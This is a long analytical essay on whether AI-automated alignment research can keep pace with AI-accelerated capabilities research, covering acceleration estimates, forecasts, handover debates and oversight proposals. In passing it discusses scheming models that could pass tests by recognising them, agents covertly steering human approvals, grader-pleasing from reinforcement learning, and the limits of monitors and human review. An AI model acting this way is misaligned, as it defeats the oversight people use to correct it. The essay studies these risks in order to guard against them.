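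The evidence doesn't support letting agents choose research directions on their own. The sabotage tests check for harmful actions in assigned tasks, so they could miss what Clymer calls sabotage by omission. People can ask agents for suggestions and make the choice themselves.

The case against letting a model certify its successor is stronger. The argument that current models aren't scheming rests largely on tests that found no sign of it, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them while scheming. Anthropic's pre-release audits also missed how reckless Mythos 5 could be, even though the model did not try to hide its actions in the incident Anthropic later found most worrying.

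## Will alignment research speed up as much as AI development does?

AI agents that can run scored alignment experiments can also run scored experiments to make AI more capable. If dangerous AI is nine years away, finishing thirty years of alignment work in time requires research to go a little over three times as fast. If the same agents make dangerous AI arrive sooner, alignment research has to speed up by more than that.

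### How large a speed-up would be enough?

Let *A* be the years of work that alignment still needs at human pace, and *C* the years that people would need, also at human pace, to build dangerously capable AI. Suppose AI help makes alignment research *a* times faster and capabilities research *c* times faster. Alignment then takes *A*/*a* years and dangerous AI takes *C*/*c* years, so alignment is ready in time only if

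*a* / *c* ≥ *A* / *C*.

Suppose that without AI help, alignment would take 20 years (*A* = 20) and dangerous AI would take 8 (*C* = 8). These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either. Dangerous AI would then arrive twelve years before alignment is ready. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes two years and dangerous AI takes about ten months, so alignment still comes second. To be ready by the time dangerous AI arrives, alignment research has to speed up at least 2.5 times as much as capabilities research. For example, if capabilities research becomes 10 times faster, alignment research has to become at least 25 times faster.

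Equal speed-ups don't change which comes first, but they shorten the gap. In this example it falls from twelve years to about fourteen months, so a much shorter delay to the dangerous system would be enough for alignment to be ready first. Governments would also have much less time to arrange that delay.

If alignment is easier than building dangerous AI, it needs much less help from automation to be ready in time. For example, when *A* is 4 and *C* is 8, alignment comes first if its speed-up is more than half as large as that of AI development.

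*A* might also not be a fixed amount of work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, because human values change, AI systems may change them, and no general procedure can certify how a complex system will behave in every situation. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. Bootstrapping needs more than that but less than a permanent solution, since each new system must be aligned enough to do the work people give it safely. The condition then applies to every generation, so making the next system safe enough must not take longer than building it.

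### Two feedback loops

Neither speed-up would stay constant, because each new model can help build the next one. Carlsmith describes this as two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that leads to more capable systems, which then do the research better. In the safety loop, people safely use AI systems to improve alignment, risk assessment and their ability to hold development back. Those improvements let them safely use more capable systems.

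The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it. Carlsmith expects that if alignment research still depends on human labour when capabilities research doesn't, developers will quickly end up with systems they can't control, unless they hold capabilities development back a great deal. He also worries that they could move too fast to benefit from the "sweet spot", where AI is useful for safety but not yet able to disempower humanity. If the speed of progress doubles, a range of capability that would have lasted two years lasts only one.

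AI can help in ways other than alignment research. Carlsmith's examples include making the world's computer systems harder to break into and watching for AI systems that have escaped control. These defences raise *C*, because an AI then has to be more capable to be dangerous.

But safety research can use AI labour only when people have good reason to trust it. A reckless company can put a new model to work on capabilities as soon as training ends. If careful testing keeps the same model from the safety team for six months, and capabilities are advancing at twice their old pace, the team starts behind by as much progress as used to take a year.

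### Why the slowest steps matter most

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The other parts soon take up most of the running time. Amdahl's law also applies to research in which AI does some steps and people do the rest. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, and the remaining steps take as long as before, the whole speeds up by

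1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*).

Suppose, again for illustration, that AI does 80 per cent of alignment work 50 times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) ≈ 4.6.

If AI does 95 per cent of capabilities work 50 times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/50) ≈ 14.5.

With *A* = 20 and *C* = 8, alignment then takes 4.3 years and dangerous AI takes about seven months. Although AI does most of the work in both fields, it speeds up alignment research only about a third as much as capabilities research. For alignment to be ready in time, its speed-up needs to be 2.5 times that of capabilities research.

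Making the AI faster would hardly help. Even if it did its 80 per cent of alignment work instantly, the other 20 per cent would limit the overall speed-up to five. It would help much more to automate a larger share of the work:

| Share of alignment work that AI does 50 times faster | Overall speed-up | Time to finish 20 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 8.5 | 2.4 years |
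| 95% | 14.5 | 1.4 years |
| 99% | 33.6 | 7.2 months |
| 99.9% | 47.7 | 5.0 months |

In this example, dangerous AI arrives after 6.6 months, and alignment work that is 99 per cent automated would finish about two weeks too late. Finishing in time would require automating roughly 99.2 per cent. In 2023 Leike expected AI eventually to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, and only the higher figure would be enough here.

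Real research may be more flexible than the formula. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a similar model to study how much faster coding helps Anthropic's researchers. A reader of his analysis considered a case in which the researchers had spent half their time on work other than coding. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the code they produce. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Researchers can sometimes replace scarce judgement with experiments that take little effort, for instance by testing all ten of their ideas instead of carefully choosing one. This is easiest when each experiment produces a clear score.

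### How much faster is capabilities research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

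The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop might mean that the measurements had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

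METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Data on unreleased models was especially important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

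In the illustrative example, dangerous AI would arrive in four years instead of eight under METR's central estimate. Alignment research would then have to run at five times human pace to finish first. It would need 3.25 times human pace at the low figure of 1.3, and 7.5 times at the high figure of 3.

#### What a doubling implies about researchers

A doubled rate of progress probably means that AI has made the researchers themselves much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument goes like this:

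1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. To find better algorithms, researchers need labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. If AI adds only labour, it has to multiply labour by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
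3. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After several months of faster progress, they need even more labour to keep up the new pace, so Cotra puts the present figure at around ten.

She calls this figure very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported from using internal models, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

#### Anthropic's threshold

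Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A company meets it if it sees, or expects to see, two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

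In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

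This disagreement shows how hard it would be to respond in time. Faster progress shows up in a benchmark trend only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A company that waits for proof that capabilities research is pulling ahead could therefore get it too late to move people and computing power to alignment.

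#### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

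By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's remark does not necessarily contradict the October finding. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company might need more and more AI help just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support his claim, so the October report remains the better evidence about DeepMind. The report is also a reason not to assume that every company has sped up as much as Anthropic.

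### How much time do the new forecasts leave?

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

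The group mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone who wrote the update now expects this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

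They used several methods, which gave different dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

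Most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic and assume that recent trends will continue, so they are not independent. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

If AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything counts as dangerous, and it arrives at the end of 2027, alignment researchers have about thirteen months from early December 2026. To finish twenty years of work in that time, research would have to average more than eighteen times human speed, starting immediately. A superhuman AI researcher could provide much of that speed, but Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align one. Using it to finish the alignment work would therefore raise the circularity objection again.

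### Why alignment research may gain less

Capabilities researchers usually have clearer measures of success than alignment researchers. They can check whether a model writes working code, solves a maths problem or predicts text better. Developers can use the same checks to train AI systems on those tasks. This is harder when people can't define success or have to wait a long time to see it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. The models were still improving quickly but were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In another, the models did worse than people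 at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure to design useful evaluations matters a great deal for alignment, because Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck once agents can generate and test ideas. METR's test was about evaluations in general, and capabilities researchers need new evaluations too. But capabilities researchers can often use tasks with known answers, while alignment researchers have to find out whether a model would behave well in situations they cannot safely create.

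Alignment also has few experts, little good research for AI systems to learn from, and conceptual questions whose answers people judge badly. If AI can't speed up work on these questions, even a few of them could limit the overall speed-up as much as the last 20 per cent did in the Amdahl example.

When Leike proposed the alignment MVP in 2022, he conceded that a system able to help with alignment might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more. By the time AI made significant contributions to alignment, he wrote, it might already be automating machine-learning research. He expected that to happen anyway once models were capable enough, so he didn't think building an alignment MVP would change the overall rate of AI progress. This answers the complaint that his plan would cause the acceleration, but it doesn't solve the timing problem, because AI help with alignment would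 still come late.

### Why alignment research may gain more

Agents built for capabilities research can also do much of the empirical work in alignment, because the two need the same skills. But shared tools tend to speed up both fields equally, which is enough only if alignment was going to be ready first anyway. Experiments may be automated before conceptual work is, so Cotton-Barratt prioritizes work that would make automated experiments more useful, such as deciding what they should measure.

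Alignment research could gain more than capabilities research from the same tools if it depends less on computing power. Carlsmith thinks that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. In Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles overall capabilities progress because computing power limits it. Suppose AI also makes alignment researchers ten times as productive, and ideas do not get harder to find. If labour and computing power matter equally in alignment research, it would speed up by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, which is 1.6 times the speedup in capabilities. If alignment research depended on labour alone, it would speed up tenfold, or five times the speedup in capabilities.

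The ratio of 2.5 in the illustrative example lies between these two cases, so alignment could come first without extra computing power. But this requires AI to make alignment researchers ten times as productive at all their work, including the judgements that models still make poorly.

Companies could also give alignment more computing power. Suppose a company raises alignment's share from 5 to 20 per cent and takes the difference from capabilities research. In Cotra's model, with labour unchanged, four times as much computing power doubles the speed of alignment research. Capabilities research falls from 95 to 80 per cent of the total and slows by only about 8 per cent, so the speed of alignment research relative to capabilities research more than doubles. The gain is this large because alignment's initial share is so small. Extra computing power would do less for conceptual questions that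 experiments can't settle. Companies also may not choose to make this change. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never received anything close to its promised 20 per cent.

AI might find better ideas as well as test ideas faster. A new approach that cut the remaining alignment work from 20 years to 10 would lower the required ratio from 2.5 to 1.25. Alignment may have more such ideas left to find than capabilities research, because far fewer people have worked on it. But capabilities research could benefit too, and an idea that halved *C* would bring the required ratio back to 2.5.

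### How much faster is alignment research itself?

None of these measurements covers alignment research separately. METR's estimate is about capabilities on well-specified tasks, and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported combines safety work with other work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

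Leike's informal poll of alignment managers comes closer, since it implied that AI tools were adding 11 to 33 per cent to their teams' output in November 2025. Even if research speed rose by as much as output, this is far below the fivefold speed-up needed in the illustrative example when capabilities progress doubles. But the poll is a year old, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers show that alignment research on some problems can go much faster. These results aren't enough to estimate how much the whole field would speed up, because nobody knows what share of alignment work resembles those problems.

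To measure the speed-up directly, researchers would need a scale for progress in alignment. Capabilities researchers have indices such as AECI, which are imperfect but let METR compare one year with another. The nearest equivalents in alignment are audit scores such as Petri's. But a model's score can improve quickly while researchers make little progress on aligning systems whose work people can't understand, and that problem may make up much of *A*.

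## Does the plan make regulation and slower development unnecessary?

AI help speeds up alignment research, and governance adds years in which to do it. The faster the research, the more gets done in each added year. As a rough illustration, suppose alignment needs thirty years of work at today's pace and only nine years are available. Without AI help, researchers would need 21 extra years, and it is hard to imagine governments holding AI back for that long. If AI triples the pace, researchers finish 27 years of work in the nine and need only one extra year for the rest.

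Automation could therefore make a short delay enough when otherwise a very long one would be needed. On the same figures, a speed-up of about 3.3 would remove the need for any delay if the AI didn't also bring dangerous systems closer. But it probably would bring them closer, and companies would also have to choose to use their AI for alignment.

### Would companies put the AI to work on alignment?

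Most researchers at AI companies work on capabilities, and critics of bootstrapping ask why a company would use human-level AI any differently. When the first company builds such systems, its nearest rival may be only a few months behind. The company would then have the same reason to keep developing more capable AI that it has now, and it would still have that reason after building the next model.

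A company might reasonably concentrate on capabilities while its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, then move most of its AI labour to alignment when the danger is closer. OpenAI has shelved a model that failed its alignment tests and paused one kind of training for two weeks, so companies will accept some delay. But the switch would require a far greater sacrifice, and OpenAI reportedly never came close to giving its superalignment team the promised 20 per cent of computing power. A company that intends to switch could make its intention more believable by moving some staff and chips to alignment now.

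Another answer is for a company to keep a fixed share of its labour on alignment, say 5 per cent, without moving more over from capabilities. As AI multiplies all of the company's labour, the alignment team gets stronger while the models get more dangerous. But the capabilities teams get stronger at the same rate, so this works only if alignment would have been ready in time anyway or if it gains more from the extra labour than capabilities research does.

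Companies also have a growing incentive to remove human supervision. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, according to Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Halving the waiting would make a session run about 1.7 times as fast, and removing the rest would then triple that speed. Research as a whole would gain less, since one person can run many sessions at once, but the last bits of human involvement are still the most tempting to cut.

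#### Does competition force everyone to rush?

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that competition doesn't always make rushing the rational choice. (He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) His example has two rival countries:

- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. Otherwise your country shapes the future.
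- If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent. Otherwise the rival shapes the future.
- If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and the future is somewhere between the two.

If the rival is rushing, you do better by rushing too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent. To compare the two choices, count extinction as 0 and a future that your country shapes as 1, and let *v* be the value you put on the in-between future. Rushing is worth 0.5 on average, and going slowly is worth 0.9 × *v*. Going slowly is therefore better if

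*v* > 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

A country that thinks the in-between future is more than 56 per cent as good as its own victory should go slowly if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both wait for it. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. But Carlsmith adds that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway. Even two cautious leaders each need a way to see that the other has slowed down, and better alignment research can't provide that as inspections and agreements can.

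In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under the plan that requires the most political will and 75 per cent where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap between them partly reflects the extra safety work that political will would allow. If they are even roughly right, it matters a great deal whether companies and governments give the technical work enough time and resources.

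### How much of the research have companies already handed over?

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into execution, review and decisions, and describe how much of each part AI agents now do. They rely mostly on figures that companies published voluntarily.

| Part of the research | What AI agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Write more than 90% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, filter training data, rate answers | Assign tasks and step in when needed |
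| Review | Monitor other agents and summarise test results | Read a very small sample of what the monitors flag |
| Decisions | Propose and sometimes choose experiments | Set the overall direction and approve major steps, such as releases |

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The increase shows that staff are delegating much longer pieces of work, but the figure doesn't measure how many research projects Claude chooses. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

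Pistillo and colleagues go somewhat beyond this evidence in their summary by writing that companies are increasingly handing off decisions such as safety assessments. In the main text, they call decisions the least advanced of the three parts and say that people still control the important approvals. But they give early signs of change, including an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

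OpenAI's figures imply that people were asked to review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' records, and the share at Anthropic is even smaller. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, because AI monitors cover most of the activity and people can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample. The number of serious problems that both the monitors and the people miss matters more, but neither company has published a test of that.

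Human reviewers can also be too slow. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a larger incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers worked at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 transcripts a week, they would need nearly two years to finish. A company would presumably review faster in an emergency, but outsiders don't know how much faster.

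Even explicit human approval can be weak evidence of human control. In one experiment, researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and the people the agents were helping chose that option 86 per cent of the time. In alignment research, a company could therefore put a person in charge of every major decision and still let agents settle most of them.

### Who would direct the research?

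In late 2026, a public argument broke out over "handoverism", the view that humanity should eventually hand control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that executives at other companies objected to the view, common inside Anthropic, that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding any such view about human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish.

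Alignment research is hard to place in either category because designing a training method is a task, like writing software, but the AI that does it also shapes later systems. Amodei recognised this problem. He said companies may need to slow down or stop in certain cases, including when AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision, because capabilities could then advance faster than people can control them.

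Sam Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Dario Amodei has also disavowed it. Some critics don't believe him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

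The companies' alternatives to handing over control matter more for the alignment plan than Amodei's private beliefs. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most AI companies know handover is unwanted but have nothing better, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control. It is less of a problem for an alignment MVP, which can do a great deal of research while people still direct it.

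Some researchers think that refusing to plan for handing alignment research over to AI makes things worse. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the argument. The roadmap, a rough draft published alongside a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicts that companies will increase capabilities too quickly but keep people nominally in the loop for too long, until those people are too slow to follow the research and the AI is running it without anyone having decided that it should. It recommends that a company instead define thresholds for the handoff in advance, watch for them, and hand over deliberately if that is better than the other options.

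Both sides should therefore want a written list of the decisions that only people may make. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell whether a company is keeping its promise of human control.

### More time near human-level AI

Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research would somewhat reduce the need for restraint, because capabilities research would not have to wait for a few slow human researchers. But he considers restraint "extremely important" even if automation works. Researchers who have to do years of alignment work in a few months, while AI is rapidly improving itself, will have little chance to notice mistakes or change course.

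MIRI favours an internationally coordinated halt and considers several alternatives unacceptably risky, including a US national AI project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. It doesn't expect unaligned AI to solve alignment, so it wants the extra time used to develop better human researchers instead. People who share this view have little reason to permit alignment experiments on advanced AI during a halt, since the same experiments might make AI more capable.

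Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. Some countries might refuse to join, a new government might leave the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to detect research on better algorithms. If the halt is going to end, he thinks people should use the time for alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research. Regulators would then have to do more than enforce a ban. They would have to permit useful experiments, set a safety standard for the next generation of AI, and decide when a company had met it.

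#### How long is a delay worth?

A delay has drawbacks even if everyone obeys it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of waiting would lead to many preventable deaths. Carlsmith describes an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people alive today and generally supports a slowdown of a few years at most. Its result depends more on how fast the risk falls during the delay than on how high the risk is at the start.

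Carlsmith also counts future generations and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent a year. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

Automated research strengthens the case for a short delay and weakens the case for a very long one. Suppose human researchers would reduce the risk by half a percentage point a year alone, and by five points a year with AI help. A delay that was doubtful on Carlsmith's range would then be clearly worthwhile. But researchers would also find the easier improvements sooner, and there would be less reason to keep waiting once the risk stopped falling quickly.

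#### Two versions of a slowdown

*AI 2040* describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for what governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group doesn't predict that Plan A will happen. It also doesn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk of extinction.

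80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. Progress would continue at closer to its historical pace. The world would still change very quickly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. Regulators would have to control what AI research agents worked on rather than ban them, since a ban would also remove most of the help with alignment.

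The alignment roadmap published with the scenario is for a much less favourable situation, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and there is no treaty. It has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The company gets ready while its models are too weak to pose major existential risks or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation.** AI becomes very useful for research, and scheming becomes a serious concern. The company tries to control the models and get good safety work out of them.
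3. **Pause.** The company stops making its models more capable once they could, if they were aligned, take over both AI development and safety research. It then spends most of its lead making them trustworthy.
4. **After handoff.** The AI manages the development of its successors. It needs the remaining lead to do this safely.

The pause comes late because more capable models can do more safety research per month. If the company can't control models that capable, it has to pause earlier.

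A few months may not be enough. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and reserves one month for the period after handoff. To fit thirty years of alignment work into the other five months, research would have to run 72 times as fast as it does today. If governments gave the company three more years, about nine times as fast would be enough. People who think much less work remains will find the short pause more promising, but the roadmap says an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of a plan with so few resources.

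#### Who ends up with the power?

Carlsmith's biggest worries about international restraint include giving a few governments too much control over AI and letting authoritarian countries catch up. But a race could also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project warns that even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A tries to avoid both outcomes by making research public and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier.

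These worries are a reason to care about how governments restrain AI, and someone could reject a particular treaty because of them, but they don't make alignment research any faster.

### A limit that companies could agree on

Some people hope AI companies can manage the risk by steadily improving how they train and monitor models. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, has proposed using monitoring and aligned AI to keep misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, even Barak thinks this won't succeed on the current path. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

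The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such limits would suit bootstrapping well, because alignment researchers would get time at each level of capability before anyone moved to the next.

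The companies would need a shared measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a 10 per cent chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a 20 per cent chance has a perplexity of 5. An agreement might forbid a company from going below a certain perplexity until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

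Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit on text prediction could still use it to make its model better at research or hacking. More reinforcement learning could be bad for alignment, since at least one such training run made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to please its grader.

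Kaplan objects more to the measure than to the idea of a limit. A set of capability tests would cover more, though companies could tune their models to those too. A harder problem is deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard. If the companies decide for themselves, each will judge its own safety evidence while its rivals wait to move ahead.

### Computing power and outside checks

Time near human-level AI helps only if alignment researchers can use it, which requires chips to run experiments as well as AI agents to design them. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. A large team of automated alignment researchers with few chips would have a similar problem if alignment experiments depend even partly on computing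 power.

Governments could require companies to reserve computing power for alignment. To avoid disputes like the one over OpenAI's pledge, the rule would have to specify the share, whether it grows with the company's total, the period it covers, and which work counts. A pause in training larger models would also free chips for alignment, though a company might prefer to use them to serve customers. Someone outside the company would also have to check the accounts, as METR had planned to do at Anthropic until Anthropic dropped the check.

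#### What inspectors could measure

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a common standard for reporting on handoff. Companies could report confidentially, and independent assessors would check what they said. The proposed measures include:

- **Planted flaws.** Testers insert known problems, such as a hidden weakness in some code, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.
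- **Time to repair.** Companies report how long they take to notice, review and fix a real problem.
- **Agents' freedom.** Companies report which kinds of research AI leads, and how much computing power agents can use without permission.
- **Human decisions.** Companies list the decisions they reserve for people. Testers then slip in bad proposals and count how many the people reject.

The planted flaws would test the whole system instead of one part. Suppose AI monitors flag 95 per cent of the flaws, an automated filter passes on 80 per cent of those, and human reviewers recognise 90 per cent of what reaches them. People then catch

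0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 68%

of the flaws, and almost a third get through. A company that reported only the monitors' score would make its supervision look much better than it was. Airport security already uses this kind of test by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The results may be a little too good, since people and AI models can behave differently when they suspect a test.

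Such checks need not slow development much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and it opposes overregulating AI in the short term. Reporting rules would fit that approach and would also make later restraint more practical. Two bills in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give officials emergency powers over AI, but officials can use them well only if they know what the companies' agents are doing.

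Plan A goes much further. Under its "total research transparency", nearly everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, as *Total research transparency would be nice* explains. Outsiders could also run their own experiments. Many more people, including people with no stake in the company, could then look for mistakes in an alignment argument. In the present race, this openness would also help every competitor build more capable models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. Full openness therefore makes more sense alongside an enforceable speed limit, whereas confidential inspections could begin without one.

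Carlsmith would like domestic law to impose stricter requirements than reporting. Before building a system that might endanger humanity, a company would have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party would have to certify that it met clear standards. The certifiers would not have the company's commercial reasons to approve the system, but they would still have to judge whether the alignment research was sound, and they might need AI help to do it. They could more easily check how long a company had paused, how many chips it had given to alignment, and how often its reviewers caught a planted flaw.
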